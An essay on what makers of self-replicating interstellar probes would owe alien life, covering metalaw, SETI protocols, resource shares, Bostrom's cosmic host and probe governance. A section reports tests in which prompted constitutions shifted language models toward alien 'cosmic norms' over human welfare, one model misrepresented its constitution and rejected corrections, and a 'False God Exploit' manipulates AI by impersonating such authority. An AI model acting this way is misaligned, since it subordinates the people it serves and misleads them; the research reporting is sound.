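No law settles what the makers of a probe from Earth would owe a technological civilisation it reached at another star. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states owe consideration only to one another, and COSPAR's planetary protection policy exists to protect research. The makers might have a duty not to interfere with the civilisation, to leave it a fair share of space and matter, or to help it. Fulfilling the first duty would not guarantee fulfilling the others, because an expanding civilisation could avoid all interference with its neighbours and still confine them to a single star or fail to help them as they died out.

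### Not interfering

In 1956, before anyone had launched a satellite, the American lawyer Andrew Haley told an astronautical congress in Rome that humanity would need "metalaw", a system of law for dealings between any intelligent species. He rejected the Golden Rule as its basis because treating aliens as humans like to be treated could injure or kill them. Time magazine reported his alternative: "We must treat them as they desire to be treated." According to *Xenology*, an online book about extraterrestrial life, Haley also proposed that nobody should visit an inhabited area before making intelligible contact and establishing that a visit would endanger neither side.

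In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan developed metalaw into eleven rules. He derived them from Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act. *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* (Freitas, 1977) lists the rules from most to least important.

| Subject | Fasan's rules, with their rank |
|---|---|
| Interference | Every species has a right to self-determination (4). Species must avoid harming one another (5). |
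| Shares | All intelligent species have equal rights in principle (3). Each is entitled to its own living space (6). |
| Help | Whoever does damage must repair it (9). Helping another species is an ethical principle but not a legal duty (11). |
| Limits | No species has to do the impossible (1) or comply at the cost of its own survival (2). Each may defend itself (7). Preserving one species comes before developing another (8). |
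| Agreements | Species must keep their treaties (10). |

The case for leaving others alone comes mostly from human history. Freitas cites the historian William McNeill, who thought that contact might do little harm if people were free to accept or reject what it offered. If they had no choice, as in a direct physical confrontation, he expected contact to end human civilisation as we know it. A civilisation can ignore a radio message but not a self-replicating probe that starts mining its planetary system. The best-known version of the duty to leave others alone is Star Trek's fictional Prime Directive, which, as Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012) recalls, gives each sentient species the right to live "in accordance with its normal cultural evolution".

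Taken strictly, this duty would rule out most large-scale expansion. Freitas points out that merely learning of a more advanced civilisation could change how a society develops. Astronomers have already checked about 100,000 galaxies for large-scale engineering. With similar telescopes, a society hundreds of millions of light years away could discover a civilisation that had enclosed its galaxy's stars. The expanding civilisation would then be interfering with societies it had never heard of. A workable duty has to forbid particular effects, such as harm or a society's loss of control over its own affairs.

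Haley's condition about prior contact also has the odd result that a visitor who relied on radio would have had to stay away from Earth until about a century ago, whatever was happening here. Earlier societies, such as the Roman Empire, could not have answered a radio message.

Bohlander argues in *Metalaw* that Haley's main rule cancels itself out when two species want incompatible things, because each must do what the other wants and neither may insist on what it wants itself. In an example adapted from Patricia Sterns, humans fight a war alongside aliens who customarily enslave and eat the defeated. The rule seems to require the humans to join in, because refusing would offend their allies. It also seems to require the allies to excuse them, because taking part would violate basic human values. No court exists that could decide between them.

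This objection is less damaging than it looks, since many wishes are compatible. If a civilisation wants outsiders to stay away from its planet, Haley's rule clearly requires them to do so. Bohlander's other objection is that a species could combine Fasan's rules on self-defence and preservation to justify exterminating another. This matters more for expansion, because a frightened species might treat self-replicating probes that arrived without warning as an attack.

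### What the signal protocols cover

Scientists have agreed procedures for contact, but these deal with signals and are much narrower than metalaw. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organisation, adopted its first declaration on detecting alien intelligence. Denning, Garrett and colleagues, who helped revise it, describe it as a voluntary framework. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), the academy's committee drafted a supplement about replies in 1995, and a paper presented both documents to the UN's space committee in 2000. The academy shortened and updated the main declaration in 2010.

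The current version of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 1 June. Under it, scientists who think they have found evidence of alien intelligence should first seek independent confirmation. If the evidence is confirmed, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Nobody should reply before international consultations have taken place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. A separate agreement is to set out the procedure for those consultations.

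In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) explains that the decision to reply belongs to all of humanity. This reason concerns fairness among humans, and none of the declaration's eight principles sets out a duty to the aliens. The declaration does not cover messages sent before anyone has been detected, and it addresses scientists who search for signals, not companies that launch spacecraft. A scientist who answered a signal without waiting for the consultations would therefore breach it, but someone who transmitted to a star from which no signal had been detected would not, and neither would a company that sent a self-replicating probe there. Bohlander cites the legal scholar Richard Bilder, who found that no binding legal framework covers the search for alien intelligence, although Bilder thought that scientists would largely follow the protocols in practice.

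### Leaving a fair share

Suppose a young civilisation develops spaceflight and finds that settlers hold every other star in its galaxy. The settlers have respected its independence by never touching its planetary system, but it can never have more than one star.

Whether another civilisation has a complaint depends on how anyone comes to own a star. John Locke thought people could acquire unowned things by working on them, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. The Prindle Institute has applied this condition to space, and takes it to mean that anyone who comes later must be able to use what was held in common in the same way.

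One star might well be enough for a civilisation. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the Sun's full output is more than a trillion times the energy humanity uses now. But a galaxy would be better, and a civilisation with only one star would be at the mercy of neighbours who had billions.

If Locke's condition applies to keeping property as well as to acquiring it, the young civilisation has a claim against the settlers, who still hold the stars now that there is someone to object. The settlers might reply that they wronged nobody because they took the stars before the young civilisation existed. But the claim is about their continued possession, so it doesn't depend on whether life that has not yet arisen has moral standing.

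Settlers could prepare for such claims by leaving a reserve around every planet that seemed likely to produce a civilisation. The share of the galaxy set aside would depend on how many of these planets there were. About 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light years of Earth. If the galaxy had 1,000 promising planets in regions like ours, reserves with a radius of 100 light years would take up at most 10 million systems, or about one in 10,000. But if a billion planets had microbes and settlers left a reserve around each, the reserves would overlap and cover nearly the whole galaxy.

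A civilisation that arrives after settlers have taken every star in a region is a harder case, because no rule could guarantee "enough and as good" to an unlimited number of newcomers. If each civilisation takes half of what remains, there is always something left, but the tenth gets only about a thousandth of the region. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* proposes a limit of one eighth of the Solar System's resources. If every civilisation took an eighth of a galaxy, the ninth would get nothing.

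*Libertarianism* (Vallentyne, 2006) describes two views of what the first to arrive would owe the rest. Right-libertarians typically hold that whoever first discovers, works on or claims a resource may keep it and owes others little or nothing. Left-libertarians hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way, so whoever claims them may have to compensate others for their value. On the left-libertarian view, civilisations that arrived later might not be able to demand a star, but they could demand compensation, perhaps in energy or knowledge.

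Robert Nozick sometimes gave Locke's condition a weaker reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*. On this reading, private property only has to leave nobody worse off than they would be if everyone could freely use whatever they wanted. That would give latecomers in space almost no protection, because the fastest probes would also have reached the stars first under free use.

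Temporary ownership might suit other civilisations better. Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024) quotes a proposal by the philosopher Rebecca Lowe for time-limited rights to plots in space. Holders would keep their profits but pay a rent that varied with supply and demand. They would get some of the rent back if they met conditions based on Locke's, such as helping to reduce poverty.

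Temporary rights are well suited to starlight. Collecting a star's light does not make it burn faster, so a civilisation could use a star for a billion years and pass it on with as much fuel as it would have had anyway. By contrast, nobody could return a dismantled planet in its original state. Rent would also be difficult to arrange, since there is no authority to set it or collect it from civilisations thousands of light years apart.

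The main objection to leaving a share for others is that a civilisation it was not meant for may take it. If expanding civilisations are common, stars that humanity set aside for its young neighbours would probably go to the next expanding civilisation to arrive. To prevent this, humanity would have to send machines to keep newcomers out. It would then be acting on behalf of beings who had never asked it to decide who could use the stars.

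Some newcomers may have nowhere else to go. Bohlander imagines a ship arriving in Earth orbit carrying most of the members of a nomadic civilisation, and asks whether laws against exterminating a people would forbid destroying the ship if humanity otherwise risked enslavement or extinction. If the nomads posed no such threat, Fasan's rule about living space would give them a strong claim, because they would need somewhere to live and a civilisation with thousands of stars could spare one. Travellers who had left a safe home only to gain more territory would have a much weaker claim.

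### Helping

Fasan ranked help last and did not make it a legal duty. This seems too lenient for a civilisation that could save an entire species with almost no sacrifice.

Suppose machines from Earth have settled the edge of a planetary system whose inhabitants have farms and cities but no telescopes. The machines detect an asteroid that will kill all the inhabitants in 50 years, and could deflect it unseen with a small push. The usual reasons for non-interference do not apply, because the inhabitants would learn nothing about the visitors and would develop just as they would have if the asteroid had been going to miss. Nobody could ask them what they wanted, but we can fairly safely assume that they would prefer to live. Someone who let the asteroid hit out of respect for their natural development would be valuing that development above their lives.

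Respect for others' freedom justifies some restraint. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They might refuse to inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, because replacing the child's choice would disrespect the child's autonomy. But this would not justify standing by if the child were drowning, since a rescue would preserve the child's ability to choose.

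War is a harder case because helping often means taking sides. Bostrom notes that third parties in human wars can offer humanitarian aid, promote the laws of war and propose settlements that benefit everyone. He also warns that clumsy meddling can do harm and draw the helpers into the fighting. Outsiders who barely understood an alien species' language or politics would be especially likely to make things worse. Helpers can also become rulers, and European empires often defended conquest as a benefit to the conquered.

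If an alien civilisation were losing control of a powerful AI, neighbours who stopped the AI might save its makers, but they would also be protecting their own territory. They would therefore have a motive to exaggerate the danger, and might go on to control the civilisation they had rescued.

Distance limits who could help a civilisation in danger. Observers 500 light years away would see a war 500 years after it began, and their probes would take at least another 500 years to arrive. Only someone with machines already nearby could respond in time. This would justify expanding only to set up small monitoring stations with enough equipment for a rescue, not to use every star.

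If we see no sign of aliens because they are deliberately leaving us alone, they are standing by while about 60 million people die each year. Anyone who thinks this would be wrong should hesitate to defend strict non-interference when humans are the more advanced civilisation.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

These duties concern civilisations that could affect one another directly. Bostrom argues that humanity may also have obligations to beings it will never meet. He calls them the cosmic host, meaning whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale of existence. The argument has four steps:

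1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may have norms, and may care whether they are followed in places it does not control.
3. We have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
4. We should therefore make sure that any superintelligence we build becomes a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms and contributes to the wider community.

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of how language models respond to these ideas. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and ECL for evidential cooperation in large worlds, which means cooperating with distant beings because your own choice is evidence of what similar beings will choose. In an earlier critique, the same writer argued that each step in Bostrom's case depends on the ones before it. If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of being right,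 given that the earlier steps are right, the whole argument has a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent for each step, it has about a 6 per cent chance.

### Is there a host?

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect a host. If we live in a computer simulation, there is at least one simulator. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, including extremely advanced ones. Some theories in physics imply that there are many universes. A god or a superintelligence that humans created later would also count as a host. The self-indication assumption, for those who accept it, makes a universe with many observers more likely still.

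Seeing no sign of alien civilisations does not refute Bostrom's argument, because a simulator need not be visible to us and light from civilisations beyond the observable universe has not reached us. Bostrom thinks that another civilisation within the observable universe is far from certain and arguably not even likely.

However, a universe full of advanced civilisations might still have no host in any useful sense. Each civilisation could dominate its own region while none had any influence at the largest scale, and some might not care what happened elsewhere. Bostrom accepts that the host's members could be uncoordinated or in conflict, but if they want incompatible things, there may be nothing that the host as a whole wants from us.

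### How could norms form across light years?

The LessWrong critique describes a norm as a standard that parties expect one another to keep, and that lasts because each can respond if another breaks it. It considers three ways civilisations might come to share a norm.

- **Contact.** Neighbours could negotiate, trade or threaten one another. But two civilisations 1,000 light years apart would need 2,000 years for each question and answer, and might be able to check only what the other did near their common border.
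- **Influence at a distance.** Because bargaining would be so slow, a civilisation might commit itself in advance to a fixed policy, such as rewarding anyone who left inhabited planets alone. This would work only if others trusted it to keep its promise for thousands of years.
- **Similar reasoning.** Civilisations that could never communicate might each work out what the others would probably do, and cooperate on that basis. This requires them to think alike, and minds that evolved separately may not.

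The best evidence for a host therefore gives little support for shared norms. An infinite universe would contain other civilisations, but almost all would be too far away ever to exchange signals with us. Of the three mechanisms, only similar reasoning could connect us to them, and it is the most speculative. Nearby civilisations could negotiate with us, but we have no evidence that any exist.

Bostrom suggests that norms could also arise because advanced societies, with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves, might all be drawn towards similar values. He argues that the limited convergence among human societies so far is not strong evidence against this, because their circumstances will change so much. That reply answers an objection, but it gives no positive reason to expect agreement between species that have never had anything in common.

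### Norms or domination?

Bostrom's prudential reason for respecting cosmic norms is that the host might be able to help or harm us. It could do so directly if we met it or were living in its simulation. It could also affect things we care about in its own territory, depending on how it expected us to behave.

He offers three kinds of moral reason. Cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. We might owe the host deference, as a guest should follow the rules of a house. Or the host might know more about morality than we do.

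The LessWrong critique argues that a rule is domination, not a norm, if a stronger party can impose it at almost no loss to itself. The weaker party has a good prudential reason to obey, but may have no moral one. The clearest example is a simulator, which could change or end our world whenever it liked. We may also differ too much from such a host to share any morality with it. *Xenology* argues against Fasan that Kant's principle cannot govern relations between beings with very different kinds of awareness, any more than it can guide how people treat beehives.

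Bostrom's examples of deference involve less extreme differences in power. In one, you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked to keep the window open. You may have a moral reason to respect their wishes, even if you are strong enough to close it. But the passengers have as much right to be in the compartment as you do, and a guest has usually chosen to visit the house. Humanity did not choose to enter the host's territory, and it is not clear that our part of the universe belongs to the host.

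The argument from superior knowledge is stronger. If there are moral truths, beings who surpass us in every other kind of inquiry would probably know more of them. One objection is Bohlander's point, made about metalaw, that being rational does not make anyone ethical. Nazi Germany had some of the most advanced science of its time, and intelligent criminals are more dangerous than stupid ones. Bostrom could answer that knowing what is right is different from doing it. But then we should defer to the host's moral beliefs, and not necessarily to the rules it enforces.

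### Can anyone find out what the norms are?

Bostrom accepts that humans often do not know what cosmic norms require. He thinks a superintelligence would be better at working them out, which is one reason the host might want us to build one. The LessWrong critique questions whether reasoning would be enough. For example, observation may be the only way to learn whether other civilisations exist.

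People would also be unable to check what a superintelligence told them about the host. The superintelligence could be mistaken, or it could use the host's supposed wishes to justify actions it had other reasons for taking. In the later tests, output from Google's Gemini model described a similar danger, which it called the "False God Exploit", in which someone could manipulate an AI that deferred to the host by pretending to speak for the host.

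The critique proposes a minimal list of norms that many cooperative civilisations might have reason to adopt. They would keep their beliefs accurate, give some weight to every being with moral standing, prioritise preventing extreme suffering, cooperate where their choices were linked, and prefer reversible actions. The list is reasonable, but Bohlander's main complaint about metalaw, that only humans have contributed to the discussion, also applies here. The list is therefore better evidence of how humans should approach other civilisations than of what those civilisations would accept.

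### What would a good cosmic citizen do?

Bostrom describes a good cosmic citizen as cooperative, modest and law-abiding. The host's norms might let it use some resources for its own purposes, but it would not decide for itself how much it was entitled to. Influence might depend on the number of civilisations, how much energy each controlled, or who arrived first, and Bostrom thinks we should not insist on whichever system seems fairest to us. A superintelligence fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

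If there is no host, people could lose a great deal by building such a machine, because it might sacrifice human interests to the wishes of imaginary beings. But some of what Bostrom recommends would be sensible even then. He suggests that the host may care more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about its exact goals, and that an AI with easily satisfied goals would be easier to cooperate with. He points out that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A machine with similar preferences could leave a fair share for its neighbours while giving up little that it valued, even if no cosmic norm required it.

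### Tests on language models

The LessWrong writer also tested how readily present AI models would adopt this way of thinking. The test began with a 37-clause document based on Anthropic's early constitution, a set of principles for the behaviour of its Claude models. Language models then proposed amendments from six ethical positions. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists these as Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue ethics, the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and the cosmic host. A final step merged the amendments into two constitutions for a superintelligence, one assuming a 10 per cent probability that the host and its norms exist and the other assuming 90 per cent.

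The writer gave several models 30 dilemmas, with and without one of these constitutions in the prompt. Language models had written the dilemmas too, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, the model had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms.

Among the leading commercial models, Google's Gemini family was the easiest to influence. Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18 per cent of the time without a constitution and 35 per cent with the 90 per cent version. With the 10 per cent version, it chose them 15 points less often than without a constitution. The Claude models changed less, and their changes varied. The table shows how the 90 per cent constitution changed their choices, in percentage points.

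| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became less likely to choose cosmic norms when given the constitution, possibly because the constitution also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. In a dilemma about an engine that depended on trillions of suffering simulated beings, GPT-5.1 and several other models favoured cosmic norms without a constitution but chose to prevent the suffering with one.

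The writer then tried a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only the abstract reasoning about choosing policies that similar agents could share. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of choosing cosmic norms by 25 points, more than the 90 per cent constitution had. This suggests the model was responding to the reasoning as well as the cosmic language. But the new constitution also lacked the absolute priority for preventing suffering, which could explain some of the difference.

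The effects are small. Each of the 30 dilemmas accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the change in Opus 4.6 amounts to about one dilemma and the change in Gemini 3 Pro to about five. The writer ran most of the tests three times and some only once. Putting a constitution in a prompt may have much less effect than training a model on it. And because language models wrote both the constitutions and the dilemmas, the results may partly reflect how models handle one another's science fiction.

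The writer also had models discuss the host with one another. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated it, the copy instructed to be more sympathetic had largely given in by about the twentieth turn. In two panel discussions, Gemini 3 Pro had the 10 per cent constitution but attributed to it the near-certainty of the 90 per cent version. The other models corrected it with quotations, but in one discussion it never accepted the correction and accused them of inventing a more comfortable document. The error did not recur when the writer tried again in late March 2026.

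## When to expand, and what to build into the machines

The makers of a self-replicating probe would have to decide how it should treat alien life before they knew whether there was any. They could learn more by waiting, but they could not undo a launch. If each probe built two copies, probes would outnumber the stars in the galaxy within about 40 generations. Whether to wait depends first on how much would be lost by waiting.

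### What waiting costs

As space expands, galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe become permanently unreachable. Ord calculates that we lose about three each year out of some 20 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
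| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

These shares are nearly the same for any speed above about 2 per cent of light speed. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it improves the speed of the probes, the chance of success or the quality of what people do in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" for this reason. Bostrom thought cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. On Ord's figures, it would justify about 50 million.

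Ord's figures leave out the fuel that stars burn during a delay. A star like the Sun, with about five billion years left, loses another one part in 5 billion of its remaining life each year, so including this would at most roughly double the estimated loss from delay. Ord also assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

We would lose more by waiting if we had alien rivals. Suppose another civilisation is spreading towards us at nearly the speed of light, and the two territories would meet 500 million light years from Earth if we left now. If we waited a million years, they would meet half a million light years closer to us, and we would lose about 0.3 per cent of our territory. That is 15 times the loss from the expansion of space, but by waiting a century we would still lose only about one part in 3 million. The other civilisation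 might also make good use of the stars we lost.

Human rivals matter far more. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a less careful country or company launches first, someone who waits a century has a 63 per cent chance of being too late. That yearly risk is 50 million times as large as the share of galaxies lost each year by waiting. Waiting loses little only if everyone able to launch agrees to wait.

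### When looking first is worth it

A probe that has reached another star could start mining at once or look for life first. Let p be the chance that the system has life that mining would destroy, d the chance that a survey would detect it, L the net loss from destroying it, and C the cost of the delay. Looking first pays when:

p × d × L > C

L is the loss minus whatever the settlers would gain from the planet, because they give up that gain if they spare the life there. Someone who would mine a planet even if it had microbes gains nothing by finding them, and should survey only to find animals or civilisations.

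If the star has five billion years left and the value of using its whole system is set at 1, a century's delay loses 100 divided by 5 billion, or one part in 50 million. The table shows how likely life must be for a survey to be worth the delay, assuming the survey would certainly detect any life there.

| Length of survey | Net loss from destroying the life | Survey pays if the chance of life is above |
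|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1,000 | 1 in 50 billion |
| 100 years | 1 | 1 in 50 million |
| 100 years | 0.001 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.001 | 1 in 5 |

If the survey would detect only a tenth of the life it looked for, life would have to be ten times as likely for the survey to be worthwhile. Even so, a century of looking is easy to justify at any planet with liquid water, unless one thinks nothing likely to live there matters. Looking for a million years would be hard to justify if the life there mattered only slightly.

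Surveys would still be useful long after the first planets turned out to be lifeless. If one planet in 50 million had life, probes would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding none on the first 345 million or so planets they surveyed.

False alarms could deprive settlers of much more than delay would. If surveys wrongly reported life in 1 per cent of lifeless systems and settlers left those systems alone, they would lose 1 per cent of what they could have used, which is 500,000 times what they would lose by waiting a century. Such mistakes are likely, since astronomers still cannot tell whether the disputed gas on K2-18b is dimethyl sulfide or chloroethane. But settlers would lose so little by waiting that a probe could respond to a doubtful result by observing the system for thousands more years.

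The calculation assumes that the probe can survey without doing harm. But the probe would need material to repair itself and build instruments, so it would have to take some from a place it had barely examined. A small, dry asteroid would be safer than a planet or an icy moon.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The formula seems to let anyone block expansion by imagining a large enough loss. If a rock might contain beings 10²⁰ times as valuable as everything settlers could do with its star system, even a one in 10¹⁸ chance of destroying them would justify surveying the rock until the star burned out.

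One answer is that equally far-fetched possibilities point the other way. Ćirković (2018) argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that anyone who takes galaxy-destroying weapons seriously could just as well imagine a device that emits "rays of peace". Similarly, mining the rock might kill hidden beings, but leaving it alone might expose them to a disaster that miners would have prevented. Without evidence that one is more likely, neither possibility is a reason for or against mining. This reply does not apply to an ocean with a source of chemical energy, because there is some evidence that such places can support life.

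Ćirković also describes the "asteroid test", under which a human-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk people cannot yet avoid. The usual benchmark is the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, traditionally put at about one in 100 million per year. He notes the risk researcher Seth Baum's objection that nobody has studied the human consequences of a large impact well enough to know this probability.

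The test suits alien life even less well. People who accept a risk to themselves usually expect some benefit, whereas aliens would bear the risk of someone else's mining. Small risks also add up across planets, as they do for contamination. If the risk were one in 100 million per planet, settling ten billion planets would destroy life on about 100 of them. The case for a century-long survey therefore does not depend on giving great weight to remote possibilities.

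### What changes when machines decide

A human crew or an AI could reconsider its orders on arrival. But an AI's makers would have to decide in advance how much freedom to give it to do so, because they could seldom supervise it.

Ord points out that a probe that goes more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe can never report back, even if it travels at nearly the speed of light. The outward journey and the report home together cannot exceed the distance to the edge. If the probe also needs an answer, three trips must fit within that distance, so it can go at most a third of the way. A sphere with a third of the radius has only 1/27 of the volume, so in about 96 per cent of reachable galaxies a probe could never ask Earth for permission and receive a reply. Within the Milky Way it could, but the reply might take tens of thousands of years.

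Recalling the probes would be just as difficult. If Earth sent a recall signal ten years after launching a probe at half the speed of light, the signal would catch up 20 years after the launch. If the probe was travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, the signal would catch up 1,000 years after the launch. The signal would also have to reach every copy. Suppose a billion copies existed and one in a million had a broken receiver. The thousand that missed the signal would go on copying themselves, and after 20 more doublings there would be a billion again.

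Copying also spreads mistakes. If the AI in the first probe wrongly classified some kind of organism as a mineral, every probe copied from it would too. Using several designs would limit the damage from any one flaw, but would make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. If each of ten independent designs has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one has such a flaw. Using several designs may still be better if a flawed probe harms only the systems it visits, but it is worse if a single flawed design could overrun all the others.

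Engineers could use error-correcting codes to protect the original instructions from accidental changes. But a probe that skipped its surveys because of such a change would send out copies sooner than one that completed them. Even if these changes were rare, the descendants of probes that skipped surveys would tend to reach new systems first.

### Instructions for a probe

The makers could give a probe several kinds of instruction to protect alien life, and each could fail.

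| Instruction | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Look for life before using anything | The probe misses life that is buried, dormant or unlike anything its makers imagined |
| Leave exclusion zones around life | The zone is too small, or someone else takes what the probe has left |
| Limit replication | A copying error removes the limit, or the probes run out before they finish their task |
| Stop when unsure | The probe stops almost everywhere, or becomes confident too easily |

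The first instruction depends on what the makers mean by life. A list of chemicals found in Earth organisms would miss life with a different chemistry. A broader test, such as one for complex structures that persist and reproduce, might count crystals or the probe's own factories as life. It could also miss the featureless white cube described earlier, whose only sign of activity was an unusual pattern of heat.

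An exclusion zone around a planet would need to include the planet's star, or at least guarantee the planet a share of the star's light. Otherwise, a probe might build a Dyson swarm that blocks the light and freezes everything on the planet without touching it. The zone would also have to include any asteroids that the machines might knock towards the planet.

A limit on replication restricts how much harm one mistake can do. If each probe builds two copies and the line ends after 10 generations instead of 30, the probes can visit only about a thousand systems instead of a billion. The makers could start with a low limit and send a new line of probes once they had learned from the first. By Ord's figures, they would lose almost nothing by waiting. The main danger is that a rival would send probes with no limit.

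Stopping when unsure is the hardest instruction to specify, because the probe will never be certain that a planet is lifeless. It could hardly ever act if it had to stop whenever the chance of life was above one in a billion, but it might destroy life on many planets if it could proceed whenever the chance was below one in ten. A middle course, based on the break-even formula, is for the probe to keep looking as long as further looking is worth the delay. But its makers would still have to choose L, the loss from destroying different kinds of life, which would mean settling in advance much of what philosophers still dispute about moral standing.

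It also matters when the probe stops, because stopping after it has taken half a planet apart does not restore what was there. A safer design would have the probe do reversible work first and put off anything irreversible until its surveys were complete. If it then found a case that its instructions did not cover, it might have to leave the planet alone for good, since in most galaxies it could never ask Earth a question and receive the answer. New orders from Earth could still arrive, but their senders would not know what the probe had found.

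### Agreements before launch

None of these instructions would protect anyone from a country or company that left them out. MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought, *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests ways to delay large-scale use of space resources while people work out how to share them. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain resources, or require approval from many countries. They could also agree on rules that take effect only under stated conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

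One proposal is for new space laws or treaties to allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks this might meet little resistance today, because the relevant officials do not expect rapid expansion within the next 10 to 30 years. For the same reason, it is hard to get them to discuss the subject seriously. He warns that he has not examined his proposals in depth and that many may be mistaken.

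MacAskill also recommends agreements that expire after perhaps 20 years unless governments renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and knowing that these terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and the agreements took effect four years after that. A ban on self-replicating probes could expire in the same way and leave every option open, but if someone launched probes under a temporary permission, the effects would be permanent.

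MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why people should not leave all this to a future superintelligent AI. Some agreements, such as those to share power, may be possible only before an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. One likely reason is that all countries can gain from a promise to share while they don't know who will come out ahead, but a country that has already won has little reason to make that promise.

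80,000 Hours' *Space governance* is more doubtful about delay, because companies want profits, governments fear their adversaries, and a long delay might need more agreement than is feasible. It considers rules on property and weapons more promising, but rules that only divide resources among humans would do nothing for alien life. MacAskill's reasons for restraint also concern human power and the long-term allocation of resources. His science-only clause would still help alien life, because it would let probes search other systems before anyone could claim them.

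Inspectors would have to catch every violation, because a single self-replicating probe could start an expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg's smallest payload weighs 30 grams, so inspectors could more easily spot the large launchers and power stations needed to send it at high speed, but a slow probe might need neither.

### Could anyone enforce rules between stars?

Governments might be unable to enforce their rules once settlers had left. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, examines the physical limits on governing across interstellar distances. The Outer Space Treaty restricts states' territorial expansion in space but requires them to oversee private missions.

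Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment from a distance would fail. If one group conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and let someone else respond. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, as when ships sailed between England and Australia. A message to even the nearest star would take more than four years. Ćirković, however, considers delays of years or decades between nearby stars comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He expects serious trouble only when messages take thousands of years.

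Forethought's solution is for every probe to carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", that is more powerful than anything the settlers could build. It would stop them from seizing others' property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. Very slow probes and those that could not replicate might be exempt. Sending nightwatchmen later would not work, because settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower them.

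Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be so reliable that fewer than one failure is expected across all settlements and all of the future. The affectable universe has at least 10²¹ stars, so if each had an independent nightwatchman, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be below one in 10²¹. A flaw shared by all of them could endanger every settlement at once. A bad set of rules could also become permanent, and extensive surveillance might make life worse for the settlers. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if engineers could not guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

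These rules would not protect alien microbes, which own nothing and may be unable to suffer. They would protect an alien civilisation only if its planets counted as its property. The nightwatchman could enforce a duty to survey or an exclusion zone just as well as a property right, but its makers would have to build those rules in before launch. A nearby civilisation would then have to trust a superintelligent machine that it had no part in designing.

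### Torres and Ćirković on conflict

Some people think expansion would be too dangerous for any set of instructions to make safe. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, argues that settling the universe could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. In Torres's view, settlers would evolve into many different species with their own cultures, politics and religions. No government could rule them all, so each would fear attack by the others, much as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people would without a state. This would lead to constant conflict and enormous suffering.

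Ćirković replies that war between stars would rarely make sense. Defenders would have far better information and supplies, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Even if people had settled 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, at least a billion would be left for anyone who wanted more. As for weapons that destroy galaxies, pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if their entire mass were converted to energy.

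He also argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, and that descendants with digital minds would leave natural selection behind. This is less convincing, because selection does not require biology. Ćirković himself says that an AI devoted to making spaceships would spread its values further than one devoted to making paperclips. By the same reasoning, machines that seized resources quickly could outnumber those that held back.

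His political objection is that if diversity leads to war, Torres's argument would justify suppressing diversity on Earth too. Torres could answer that settlers in different galaxies, unlike people on one planet, cannot share a government. But much of the diversity Torres fears could arise on Earth, where enemies can reach each other far more easily.

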